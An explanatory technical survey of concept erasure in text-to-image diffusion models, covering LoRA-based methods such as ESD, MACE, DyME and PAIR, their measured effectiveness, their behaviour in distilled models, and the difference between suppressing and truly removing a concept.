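# Removing concepts from generative models with LoRA fine-tuning: durability and collateral loss

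## Background: image generators, fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Concept erasure means changing a trained generative model so that it no longer produces a chosen person, style, object or kind of content. Typical targets are a celebrity's face, a living artist's style, or nudity. Developers do this by altering the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Some now use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Much of the research concerns text-to-image models, above all Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download and train further. A released model may therefore go through a good deal of training that its developer never planned, and an erasure that worked at release may not survive it.

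### From noise to an image

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until a picture is left. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, worked out the version that Stable Diffusion inherits. Training goes the other way, from picture to noise. It takes an image x₀, draws a step t at random between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in Gaussian noise ε:

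xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The factor ᾱₜ is close to 1 at the first step and close to 0 at the last, so x₁ is nearly the clean picture and x₁₀₀₀ is nearly pure noise. The network receives xₜ and t and predicts the noise ε. Training lowers the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖², where ε_θ is the network's prediction and θ stands for its weights.

A prediction of the noise also gives an estimate of the picture, because the equation above can be solved for x₀ given xₜ and ε. Early estimates are poor because many different pictures could have led to the same xₜ. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the best possible prediction is the average of all the noise that could have led to xₜ. When xₜ is mostly noise, that average corresponds to a blurry picture. The sampler therefore subtracts only a small part of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise, and runs the network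 again on the result. Ho and colleagues took 1,000 such steps per image.

The model encodes what it has learned about a celebrity's face in its weights, which shift the noise prediction at each step when the prompt contains the celebrity's name. Developers therefore can't erase the face by deleting stored photographs and have to change those predictions instead.

Running the diffusion process on full-size pixels is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that training the most powerful pixel-based models takes 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics card. To reduce this, they first trained an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent z. The diffusion process runs entirely on latents, and a decoder turns the last one back into pixels. Stable Diffusion works this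 way. Its latent is a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, according to the configuration file that Hugging Face hosts for an early version. The network that predicts the noise is a U-Net, which shrinks the grid in stages and then expands it again.

### How the prompt gets in

A text encoder converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and each vector has 768 entries (*P+*, 2023). The U-Net then receives these vectors through 16 cross-attention layers.

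Each cross-attention layer has three weight matrices of interest. The query matrix W_Q acts on the image side and produces a query for every position in the latent. The key matrix W_K and the value matrix W_V act on the text side and produce a key and a value for every token. Rombach and colleagues use the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the length of a query. Each position compares its query with every token's key. The softmax turns these comparisons into shares that add up to 1, and the position receives the sum of the tokens' values, weighted by those shares. A word's key therefore controls where in the picture the word acts, and its value controls what it adds there. The shares for each word can be drawn as a map. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows separate maps for the words "bear" and "bird" at successive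 steps of a single generation.

The prompt's words enter the U-Net only through the cross-attention layers, so these layers are an obvious place to remove a concept. But the rest of the network also holds visual knowledge. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pictures of a car generated from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention, in which positions of the image attend to one another, contributed either way. An edit confined to cross-attention can break the link between a name and a picture while leaving the layers that generate the picture unchanged.

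### Guidance

Left to itself, a model of this kind follows its prompt rather loosely. The usual cure is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they blanked out the condition at random for a share of the examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a prompt c and with an empty prompt ∅. At each step of generation the sampler runs the network both ways and combines the two results:

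guided prediction = ε_θ(z, ∅) + α · [ε_θ(z, c) − ε_θ(z, ∅)]

The term in square brackets is the change the prompt makes to the prediction. With α = 1, the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and a larger α moves the result further in the same direction. Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At α = 3.5, the guided value is 0.2 + 3.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance gives better individual images but less variety among them.

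The bracketed difference gives a developer a ready-made direction for a concept, which some erasure methods reverse. Guidance also makes a concept harder to erase, because it multiplies whatever difference remains after an edit.

Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 replace the U-Net with a transformer that processes text and image together. They learn by flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity along a straight path between noise and image, whereas older models predict the noise. FLUX Dev also takes the guidance strength as an input and returns a guided prediction in one pass, without a separate run on an empty prompt. Ziv and Sharif (2026) point out in *Haste Makes Waste?* that researchers designed and tested most erasure methods on the older Stable Diffusion 1.x models, and that their assumptions may not carry over to newer ones.

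### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model a little further, on new data or towards a new objective. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. It turns a weight matrix W0 into W0 + ΔW, where ΔW can be any matrix of the same size.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a restriction on ΔW. They worked with language models and suspected that the change a new task calls for is much simpler than the matrix it changes. So they kept W0 fixed and wrote the update as a product of two thin matrices:

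W = W0 + BA

If W0 is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model is initially unchanged.

LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning in the cross-attention matrices of Stable Diffusion. The key and value matrices always take 768-dimensional text vectors as input, according to the list of layers in *Continual Concept Personalization in Diffusion Models via Residual-Space Adaptation* (2026). In the outermost blocks of the U-Net, they map these vectors to a width of 320, so each matrix has 320 × 768 = 245,760 weights, all of which full fine-tuning would train. At rank 4, LoRA instead trains 320 × 4 = 1,280 numbers in B and 4 × 768 = 3,072 in A, a total of 4,352, or 1.8% of the original count. In the widest layers, where the matrices are 1,280 by 768, the share falls to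 0.8%.

The number of trained parameters in a LoRA depends on which matrices the developer adapts. *Adapters as Data* (2026) applies LoRA to the query and value matrices of every self-attention and cross-attention layer in the Stable Diffusion U-Net, which gives 99,648 trained parameters at rank 1. The number is proportional to the rank, so the same setup at rank 4 has just under 400,000.

Rank also limits what an update can do. A rank-4 update measures each incoming text vector along four directions (the rows of A) and adds a mixture of four fixed vectors (the columns of B) to the output. If a text vector has no component along any of the four directions, its output doesn't change. In principle this suits erasure well, because the four directions could be ones that matter for the unwanted concept and little else. But related words have related vectors, so an update that changes the output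 for one word will usually change it somewhat for related words too.

### Why LoRA spread from customising to erasing

LoRA first appealed to users because it saved memory and storage. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would take about 354 gigabytes with LoRA, against some 35 terabytes as full copies. Users can swap adapters on the same base model, or add BA into W0 so that the model runs exactly as fast as before. People who teach an image generator a new face, product or drawing style want much the same things, and Ziv and Sharif attribute LoRA's popularity for image models to its simplicity and its savings in time and memory.

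Researchers only later began using LoRA for concept erasure. Gandikota and colleagues trained the U-Net's own weights, and in 2026 Kim, Cha and colleagues wrote in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* that most erasure methods still relied on full fine-tuning and that LoRA was a recent arrival. LoRA is increasingly common for erasure but is not the standard tool. It needs fewer resources than full fine-tuning, and a small update to a fixed base model should also disturb less of what the developer wants to keep.

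The best measurements of that last point come from language models. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-weight model Llama 2 on programming and mathematics, then tested it on general language and common-sense questions. After instruction training on code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.414 on those general tests, and a LoRA of rank 64 averaged 0.509. The LoRA also learned less, solving about 42% of a set of programming problems after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning reached about 50% after eight. On mathematics, LoRA's advantage in forgetting less nearly vanished at rank 256. These figures do not transfer directly to erasing a painter's style from an image generator, which is a very different task. But they suggest that LoRA preserves a model's other abilities for the same reason that it is limited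 in what it can change. That could be a problem for erasure, which needs to remove a concept thoroughly without damaging the rest of the model.

### Why developers erase after training

An alternative to removing a concept from a trained model is to filter it out of the training images and train from scratch. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion 2.0, filtering explicit images out of the training data. According to Gandikota and colleagues, the training took 150,000 GPU-hours, or about 17 years on a single graphics card, and users complained that the filtering had hurt image quality. The filtered model also still produced some nudity. On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to elicit inappropriate images, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. *VisualErase* (2026) observes that large image collections are hard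 to filter exhaustively, and *ActErase* (2026) adds that a concept may reappear in response to harmless-looking prompts and require another round of retraining.

Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and filter the output. The first Stable Diffusion release included such a filter, but users could easily disable it because the code and weights were public. In principle, erasing a concept from the weights avoids this problem because the edited model has no separate filter to disable. It also takes little training. Gandikota and colleagues needed only 1,000 steps, with one example per step.

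Erasure must remove the target concept and preserve everything else, and *VisualErase* includes both requirements in its definition of the task. These requirements describe the model at release. If the model's weights are public, the erasure must also last when someone trains the model further. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues described their removal as permanent and said that even users with full access to the weights could not circumvent it, but they tested the edited models without training them further.

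### How researchers measure an erasure

Four measures recur in the experiments.

- Detector rate, or classifier accuracy, is the share of generated images in which an automatic classifier still finds the concept. It should be low for the erased concept and high for the ones meant to stay. Ziv and Sharif also generate five images per prompt and count the prompt as a failure if any of the five is unsafe, since a real user can simply try again.
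- CLIP score is the similarity between an image and a text once CLIP has turned both into vectors. A high score means that the picture matches its prompt.
- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two whole sets of images. It passes both through an image-recognition network, fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each set, and reports the distance between the two; lower is better. The value depends heavily on the reference set: the same model from Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against its training images and 5.24 against held-out ones. FID also takes no account of prompts, one reason why Ziv and Sharif prefer a score trained on human preferences.
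- LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is a distance between two individual images, which a neural network computes from their visual features. Researchers typically generate the same prompt from the same starting noise before and after the edit. For a concept that was meant to stay, the distance should be small.

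## How a low-rank edit removes a concept

An erasure method needs a training objective, which specifies what the model should predict in place of the unwanted concept, and a set of weights to change. LoRA concerns only the weights, so the same adapter can be trained with very different objectives. The main ones date from 2023.

### Steering away from the concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the 2023 method of Gandikota and colleagues, takes the difference that classifier-free guidance uses and reverses its sign. A frozen copy of the original model, with weights θ*, supplies the training target:

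target = ε_θ*(z, ∅) − η · [ε_θ*(z, c) − ε_θ*(z, ∅)]

Here c is a prompt that names the concept, and η sets the strength of the push. Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the frozen model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the concept's name. The name adds 0.3, so with η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The edited model therefore learns to move as far from the concept as the frozen model moved towards it.

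Each training step has three parts:

1. The model partly generates an image from the concept's name and stops at a noisy latent z.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in z with and without the name, which gives the target.
3. The edited model makes its own prediction with the name, and training reduces the squared distance to the target.

The procedure needs no photographs, because the model's own predictions define the concept.

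Guidance now strengthens the erasure. If the edited model still predicts 0.2 for the empty prompt, the name now contributes −0.3, and guidance at strength 3.5 turns that into 0.2 − 1.05 = −0.85. SDD (safe self-distillation diffusion), another 2023 method, is milder. It trains the model to predict the same noise with the concept's name as with no prompt, which is the ESD formula with η = 0. The target in the example is then 0.2, the same as for the empty prompt, so guidance doesn't change the prediction.

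Kim and colleagues tested ESD again in 2026 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, training 94.65% of the model's parameters. On prompts from I2P, the share of images in which a detector found nudity fell from 51% to 8%. For Van Gogh's style, the share fell from 59.7% to 0.7%.

### Redirecting to an anchor

The ESD target specifies what the model should avoid but not what it should draw instead. Concept Ablation, also from 2023, supplies a replacement. *RealEra* (Liu, An et al., 2024) describes it as training the model to match its noise prediction for the unwanted concept to the prediction for an anchor concept. For example, the prediction for a celebrity's name could be trained to match the one for "a person". If the frozen model predicts 0.4 for the anchor, the target is 0.4.

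The original model already makes that target prediction for some prompt, whereas −0.1 may not correspond to any prompt. However, the developer has to choose the anchor, and a close one keeps more of the picture but may also keep traces of the concept. Kim and colleagues similarly object to mapping a concept to the empty prompt, because that prompt contains no information about the scene, so mapping "nudity" to it also disturbs "person".

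### An edit without training

Unified Concept Editing (UCE, 2024) also sends concepts to anchors, but calculates the new weights directly. It edits the key and value matrices of cross-attention. *RealEra* uses the same kind of objective and writes it out:

minimise over W: Σᵢ ‖W eᵢ − W0 eᵢ*‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖W eⱼ − W0 eⱼ‖²

The vectors eᵢ represent the concepts to erase, the eᵢ* their anchors, and the eⱼ the concepts the developer wants to keep. The first sum is small when the new matrix W gives each concept to erase the output that the old matrix W0 gave its anchor. The second sum is small when the outputs for the kept concepts stay the same, and λ sets the weight of this second sum.

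Because the expression is quadratic in W, its minimum has an exact formula. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = W0 (Σᵢ eᵢ* eᵢᵀ + λ Σⱼ eⱼ eⱼᵀ) (Σᵢ eᵢ eᵢᵀ + λ Σⱼ eⱼ eⱼᵀ)⁻¹

provided the inverse exists. Subtracting W0 leaves a change whose rank is at most the number of erased text vectors. An edit that redirects a single vector is therefore a rank-one update, the same kind of object as a LoRA with r = 1, although no LoRA training took place.

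This approach is fast, but the quality of the edit is limited by the quality of the list of vectors. The formula is also a compromise between competing demands, so with many concepts it may not meet any of them exactly. *RealEra* gives this as its reason for adding LoRA training after the calculation.

### One-dimensional adapters and fused LoRAs

SPM (2024) trains the smallest possible adapter, which *DYME* (Liu, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) describes as a set of rank-one updates in selected layers, trained to map the target concept to a safe substitute. A rank-one update to a 320 × 768 key matrix has 320 + 768 = 1,088 trained numbers. To protect other concepts, SPM weights its preservation loss by their similarity in meaning to the target. When a model carries several adapters, a mechanism called facilitated transport regulates them.

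Kim and colleagues found that SPM's success varied widely with the concept. It cut images of tench (a freshwater fish) from 80.4% to 6.8% and Van Gogh's style from 59.7% to 7%, but nudity fell only from 51% to 25%, and churches from 81.2% to 70.2%. Kim and colleagues' own method removed every detectable church. Both methods trained 0.05% of the parameters in this comparison, so adapter size can't fully explain SPM's weak result on churches.

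MACE (mass concept erasure, 2024) was built to remove many concepts at once. It does so in three stages:

1. A closed-form edit changes the cross-attention matrices. Part of the problem is that a text encoder lets words influence one another, so traces of "airplane" can sit in the vectors of neighbouring words.
2. MACE trains a separate LoRA for each concept. The training lowers the attention that the image pays to that concept.
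3. MACE fuses the LoRAs, so that the finished model needs only one set of weights.

Adding the adapters together would be easier, but each adapter would then also act on every other concept's prompts. *TRACE* (Carter, 2025) reports that MACE erased 100 concepts in one model. When Kim and colleagues used MACE to erase only nudity, 2.67% of images still contained nudity. When they erased nudity and Van Gogh's style together, 5% still contained nudity, while the style disappeared completely.

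MACE can also miss prompts that imply a concept without naming it. In an example from *RealEra*, a model that had lost "airplane" still drew one when prompted with an Antonov An-225 taking off from an airport. *RealEra* tries to catch such cases by adding random noise to the concept's text vector, within set limits of distance and angle, and redirecting the resulting neighbours as well. It holds points farther away in place. Both the closed-form edit and the LoRA that follows use these extra points. This approach depends on related prompts lying near the concept in the encoder's space, which is plausible for "jet" and "airplane" but less certain for a film title and its leading actor.

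### Moving to transformers

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have no separate cross-attention layers. Their joint-attention blocks put text and image tokens in a single sequence, where each token can attend to all the others. ESD needs little change for these models, because the network's velocity prediction can replace the noise prediction in the formula. UCE has to edit different layers, and Ziv and Sharif apply it to those that first project the text into the transformer.

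EraseAnything is a LoRA method designed for these flow-matching models. Ziv and Sharif describe its distinctive part, a loss on the attention map. Each row of the map holds the shares of attention that one token gives to the others. The loss adds up the values in the columns for the concept's tokens, such as "nude". Training lowers this sum, so the rest of the sequence attends less to those tokens. An ESD-style loss changes only the final prediction, whereas this one also acts on an intermediate step inside the network.

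On FLUX Dev, Ziv and Sharif found that EraseAnything reduced the share of images with detected nudity from 25.6% to 8.2%. ESD, a method designed for an older architecture, reduced it to 5.7%. Designing a method for the newer architecture did not guarantee better results, although Ziv and Sharif had tuned ESD's learning rate and guidance strength for the new models.

### Editing only the later steps

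Several methods from 2025 and 2026 address weaknesses in this earlier work. One of them, Carter's TRACE, deals with the timing of the edit. Early denoising steps settle the layout of a picture, which many concepts share, while later steps add the details that make a face or a style recognisable. TRACE therefore trains the model to steer away from the concept only after the layout has formed, and keeps the early predictions close to the original. It combines this schedule, which an earlier method called ANT had already used, with a closed-form edit and a separate small adapter for each concept.

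The closed-form edit is a good illustration of what a rank-one change can do. Let d be the difference between the concept's text vector e_w and a neutral word's vector e_u. Carter's update is

ΔW = −W0 d dᵀ / ‖d‖²

The edited matrix ignores the part of a text vector that lies along d. If e_w = (3, 1) and e_u = (1, 1), then d = (2, 0). The edited matrix treats both vectors as (0, 1), so the concept and the neutral word become indistinguishable. It also treats an unrelated vector (1, 2) as (0, 2), so the output changes for every word with a component along d.

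Under Carter's stronger theorem, the edited model produces the same images from the concept as the *original* model does from the neutral word. The formula doesn't guarantee this in general, because the edit also moves the neutral word's vector, from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The theorem also doesn't account for traces of the concept in the vectors of surrounding words, a problem Carter acknowledges elsewhere in the paper.

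Carter reports that TRACE improves a combined score for erasure and fidelity by 5 to 10% over earlier methods, and that it works on Stable Diffusion and FLUX. These results have little independent support, since neither Kim and colleagues nor Ziv and Sharif include TRACE in their comparisons.

### Choosing adapters for each prompt

A model might need to block hundreds of characters, but a prompt usually involves only one or two. DyME (dynamic multi-concept erasure) therefore keeps a separate LoRA for each concept and switches on only those relevant to the prompt. MACE, by contrast, fuses all its edits into one model, so every edit is always active. If a prompt involves several of the blocked concepts, DyME's sampler computes a guided prediction with each relevant LoRA and averages the predictions.

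Averaging works badly if the adapters interfere with each other, which Liu, Zhang and Yuan found to be common for similar concepts. They therefore add two losses during training. One penalises pairs of adapters that change the cross-attention output in the same direction. The other applies directly to the adapters' weights, so it doesn't depend on the training prompts.

An experiment with pairs of concepts from CIFAR-100, a set of 100 everyday image classes, tested these losses. The figures give the share of images that still contained at least one of the two erased concepts:

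| Training of the adapters | Concept still present |
|---|---|
| Neither loss | 40% |
| Loss on the weights only | 34.5% |
| Loss on the attention output only | 8.5% |
| Both losses | 2% |

Most of the benefit came from the loss on attention outputs. The mathematical case for the other loss is weaker than Liu, Zhang and Yuan present it. They offer a proof that two adapters cannot interfere, for any pair of image queries, if their weights meet a certain symmetry condition. But the proof holds only when the attention pattern is the same for both adapters. If the patterns differ, their overlap need not be zero.

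DyME also has trouble with very broad requests. Liu, Zhang and Yuan built a benchmark that groups characters into series and series into brands. DyME left a recognisable character in 6.5% of images for small brands, but in 51% for the largest, which cover up to 62 characters. The unedited model produced a recognisable character in 92% of images. Because the adapters stay separate from the base model, the erasure also depends on the system detecting that a prompt calls for a concept and loading the right adapter.

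### Choosing where the update starts

An ordinary LoRA begins at zero, with no information about which parts of a matrix matter for the concept. FiDoRA, the initialisation in Kim and colleagues' method PAIR, supplies that information before training begins. It builds on DoRA, a variant of LoRA that separates each column of a weight matrix into a length and a direction:

W′ = m · (W0 + BA) / ‖W0 + BA‖

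The division scales every column to length 1, the vector m sets the lengths, and BA changes the directions. Kim and colleagues observed that large changes in direction accompanied greater damage to the image's composition, so they wanted to limit such changes to places where they would help.

FiDoRA finds those places using pairs of images. An editing model turns an unsafe picture into a safe version of the same scene, for example by adding clothes. FiDoRA then runs both sets through the network and computes the Fisher information of the weights, which is roughly the average squared gradient. A high value means a small change in the weight has a large effect on the loss. Rows of the matrix that are sensitive for unsafe images but not for safe ones get a high importance score.

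A singular value decomposition, with rows weighted by this score, extracts the most important rank-4 part of W0. FiDoRA puts that part into BA, where training can change it, and freezes the remainder. Before training, the two add up to W0, so the model behaves as before. Deleting the adapter later would leave only the frozen remainder, not the original matrix.

PAIR also uses the image pairs in its objective, which has the same form as ESD's but replaces the prediction for the empty prompt with the prediction for the safe image. If the model predicts 0.5 for the unsafe image and 0.4 for the safe one, then with η = 1 the target is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, compared with −0.1 under ESD. A second phase repeats the training with text alone, since users will supply prompts rather than paired images.

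Kim and colleagues tested the initialisation and the objective separately. These are their nudity rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Weights trained | ESD objective | Paired objective |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8.00% | 6.67% |
| Plain LoRA | 12.00% | 4.33% |
| FiDoRA | 6.33% | 2.67% |

Plain LoRA erased less than full fine-tuning with the ESD objective but more with the paired objective, which suggests that the limits of a low-rank update don't fully explain the weaker result. Changing the objective helped plain LoRA more than changing the initialisation did. Raising FiDoRA's rank from 4 to 8, 16 or 32 made the erasure worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that a low rank forces the adapter to learn the main direction of the concept, though they ran the rank test only on nudity.

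PAIR needs more preparation than ESD. Making 1,000 image pairs took about 83 minutes on one graphics card, and the erasure took another 24. With only 100 pairs, the nudity rate was 6.67%. PAIR also reduced nudity in other models, from 38.3% to 5.3% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 30% to 12% on the larger SDXL, and from 37% to 5.7% on FLUX Dev.

### Concepts with several modes

A word like "violence" covers street fights, battlefields and much else, and a fixed LoRA applies the same update to all of them. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Core LoRA*, argue that such an update averages the changes that different prompts need, which may conflict. In a simplified case, if half the prompts need a change of +1 and the other half a change of −1, the best compromise is 0, which erases nothing.

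Their adapter varies with the prompt instead:

ΔW(z) = g(z) · B C(z) A

In this formula, z is a short summary of the prompt, not the latent z above. A and B are the usual LoRA matrices, shared by all prompts. The small matrix C(z) sits between them and changes how the directions A measures connect to the directions B writes. The number g(z), between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the whole update.

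To obtain C and g, Gong and colleagues first average the text encoder's vectors for each training prompt and compress the result. They then fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the prompts as overlapping clusters. They use a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters, which is three for hate, four for sexual content and five for violence. The mixture model gives the probability that a new prompt belongs to each cluster, and a small network turns those probabilities into C(z).

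The probabilities add up to 1 even for an unrelated prompt, such as one about gardening, so on their own they are a poor guide to how strongly to apply the update. The gate g(z) therefore weakens the update as the distance to the nearest cluster grows, with distance scaled so that the cluster's edge lies at 1. The update runs at about 92% of full strength at a distance of 0.5, 50% at the edge, and less than 1% at a distance of 2.

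A language model rewrites each unsafe training prompt into a safe one, and the adapter learns to predict for the unsafe prompt what the frozen model predicts for the safe version. This also redirects to an anchor, but each unsafe prompt has its own.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, sexual content fell from 55% of images to none in the 400-image test, and violence fell from 39.5% to 5.5%. With a standard LoRA, 4.8% of images still contained sexual content and 15.3% contained violence. The theory predicts the larger gap for violence, since violence has more clusters and its prompts spread more evenly among them. Gong and colleagues also compared training gradients, which indicate how each prompt would change the adapter. For violence, the average cosine similarity was 0.21 within a cluster and 0.06 between clusters. The clusters therefore capture something relevant to the edit, but even prompts in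 the same cluster would change the adapter in rather different ways.

Gong and colleagues report an average rate of unsafe images 7.95% lower than the strongest competitor's, but the absolute difference is small, at about 4.6% versus 5.0% across the seven categories. The competitor did better on hate, harassment and shocking content.

The method also works on FLUX, where Gong and colleagues place the adapters only in the blocks that process text and image jointly. The rate of unsafe outputs fell from 44.8% to 9.8% in one test and from 34.5% to 18% in another, both using prompts that an automated search optimised to bring back unsafe content. As in DyME, the update depends on the prompt, so a developer can't add one fixed matrix BA to the weights and discard the adapter.

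### Erasure in few-step models

Many current generators are distilled versions of slower ones. A student model learns to reproduce in one to four steps what its teacher does in 28 or 50. Ziv and Sharif tested whether erasure still works on such students. They used 1,000 explicit prompts and counted the images in which the detector NudeNet found nudity:

| Model | Steps | Unedited | ESD | EraseAnything | UCE | DICE |
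|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large (teacher) | 28 | 24.3% | 8.2% | 14.8% | 18.5% | – |
| SD3.5 Turbo (student) | 4 | 32.3% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 22.5% | 3.2% |
| FLUX Dev (teacher) | 50 | 25.6% | 5.7% | 8.2% | 21.1% | – |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 4 | 32.8% | 8.4% | 16.3% | 27.8% | 5.3% |
| FLUX Schnell | 4 | 23.5% | 17.9% | 16.1% | 18.2% | 4.6% |

Schnell's teacher is undisclosed, so it has no exact partner in the table. In both known pairs, each older method left more nudity in the student than in the teacher, partly because the unedited students already produced more. Relative to the starting rate, ESD removed similar shares on FLUX Dev (78%) and its student (74%), while UCE removed a larger share on SD3.5 Turbo than on SD3.5 Large. EraseAnything failed most clearly on Turbo, where it removed only 7%, compared with 39% on the teacher.

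To find the cause, Ziv and Sharif first checked whether training for speed and training for erasure pull the weights in opposite directions, and found the two almost unrelated. A more promising explanation is that heavily distilled models are more sensitive to small weight changes. When they slightly disturbed the weights, SD3.5 Turbo's predictions changed about 2.3 times as much as its teacher's, and FLUX Schnell's changed about 4.4 times as much as FLUX Dev's. A small erasure update can therefore have large and unintended effects.

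Distillation also distorts the direction that ESD uses, because the student learns to give a guided prediction in one pass. In the earlier example, with predictions of 0.2 and 0.5 and a guidance strength of 3.5, the student would learn to predict 0.2 + 3.5 × 0.3 = 1.25 for the concept. If its prediction for the empty prompt stays at 0.2, the difference grows from 0.3 to 1.05, and the ESD target drops from −0.1 to −0.85. Raising the guidance on FLUX Dev from 1 to 3.5 enlarged the difference by a factor of 3.6.

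The concept direction also changes. Its cosine similarity between student and teacher was only 0.30 for SD3.5 Turbo and 0.07 for FLUX Schnell and FLUX Dev. Guidance explains the size of the distortion better than it explains the rotation. Raising guidance on FLUX Dev barely brought its direction closer to Schnell's, increasing the cosine similarity from 0.055 to 0.068.

Ziv and Sharif designed DICE, a LoRA method, around these findings. It combines the ESD loss with EraseAnything's attention loss and changes the training in two ways. The distortion is worst at high noise levels, which few-step models use most, so DICE first generates a clean image and then adds a random amount of noise so that training covers all levels evenly. It also penalises any departure from the unedited student's predictions, since a student no longer follows the standard flow-matching target.

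DICE had the lowest NudeNet rate on all three students. Results were less favourable with a second detector, which still flagged 43% of the images from SD3.5 Turbo, down from 66%. Failure also becomes more likely when users try repeatedly. With five images per prompt, NudeNet found nudity at least once for 12% of prompts on Turbo and 19% on FLUX SCFM.

Developers with access to the slower teacher model can also train an erasure LoRA on it and load that LoRA into the faster student. For EraseAnything, this came closer to the teacher's result than training on the student did. Running fewer sampling steps can weaken an erasure even without distillation. When Ziv and Sharif ran FLUX Dev with EraseAnything for 16 steps instead of 50, the nudity rate rose from 8.2% to 10% with the same weights.

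## Removal, suppression and what a merged adapter makes permanent

Most of the erasure rates above show only that a model has stopped producing a concept for the tested prompts. The model may still be able to produce it.

### Two definitions

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, express the difference in terms of probabilities. Let X be the set of images that show the concept and C the list of prompts that the developer targeted. Suppression means

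p_θ(x ∈ X | c) = 0 for every prompt c in C

This says nothing about prompts outside C. If a model draws no church for "a photo of a church" but adds a steeple to "a village wedding", its developer has only suppressed churches. Liu and Zhang consider a concept not genuinely removed if a changed prompt, together with a small change δ to the weights, can produce it. Removal is therefore the stronger condition

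p_θ+δ(x ∈ X | c) = 0 for every prompt c and every small δ

Both definitions are too strict if taken literally. A sampler starts from Gaussian noise, which can take any value, so nearly every image has some tiny probability. A workable definition has to require a probability below some low threshold instead of zero.

The word "small" is more of a problem, because any erasure that needed only a small edit would fail the definition, however thorough it was. If adding BA to the weights erased the concept, subtracting BA restores it, and the two changes are the same size. In practice, it matters more whether someone could find the restoring change without having the original weights.

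### Hard cases

A definition of successful removal also has to require that the model still draws everything else, because a model that returns only noise for every prompt draws no churches either. Such a model may not have lost much of what it learned. If a developer sets the weights of the last layer to zero, the other layers keep what they learned about churches, and retraining that one layer would probably be enough to make the model draw churches again.

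A model can also stop linking a word to a concept but still be able to generate the concept, as may happen after an edit confined to cross-attention. This is suppression, because another input may still produce the same picture. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, found that models with a concept erased could still generate high-quality images of it from suitable starting noise. Such evidence needs a control, however, because the starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains as many numbers as the latent of the finished image and could itself encode much of the picture.

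Researchers usually judge removal against a model trained from scratch without the concept. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models, describes the ideal as an unlearned model indistinguishable from one trained only on the data to be kept. Since this is usually impossible to check, researchers compare the two models' performance instead.

Even retraining guarantees little about what a model can produce. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man from the training data, and the new model might still produce images that resemble him, because generative models combine what they have learned from other material. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on filtered images and still produced some nudity.

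The reference model could therefore fail the strict definition of removal. Someone might get a likeness by describing the costume in enough detail, or teach the model the character with a little fine-tuning, as people do when they customise a generator with a new face. A fairer standard is that it should be no easier to make an erased model generate the concept than to make a model that never learned it do so.

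Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more narrowly, to mean eliminating the influence of particular training examples. Someone who asks a company to delete their photographs under European data protection law may want exactly that, without asking for any change to the model's output. But developers can leave out only the examples they can identify in the training data. A general concept such as "Spider-Man" comes from patterns across many examples, so there is no single set of files to delete.

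Neither of the two audits described next includes a retrained model. Both instead test edited models under conditions that go beyond ordinary prompts.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) proposes two accounts of how an erasure might work. One corresponds to the guidance formula's prediction without a prompt, which reflects which images are likely in general, and the other to the adjustment that the prompt adds.

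*Guidance-based avoidance* interferes with how the prompt steers the model, so the concept's name no longer leads to the concept, though images of it may be as likely under the model as before. *Destruction-based removal* makes those images less likely. The name still steers the model towards the concept, but the model produces the closest thing it can still draw.

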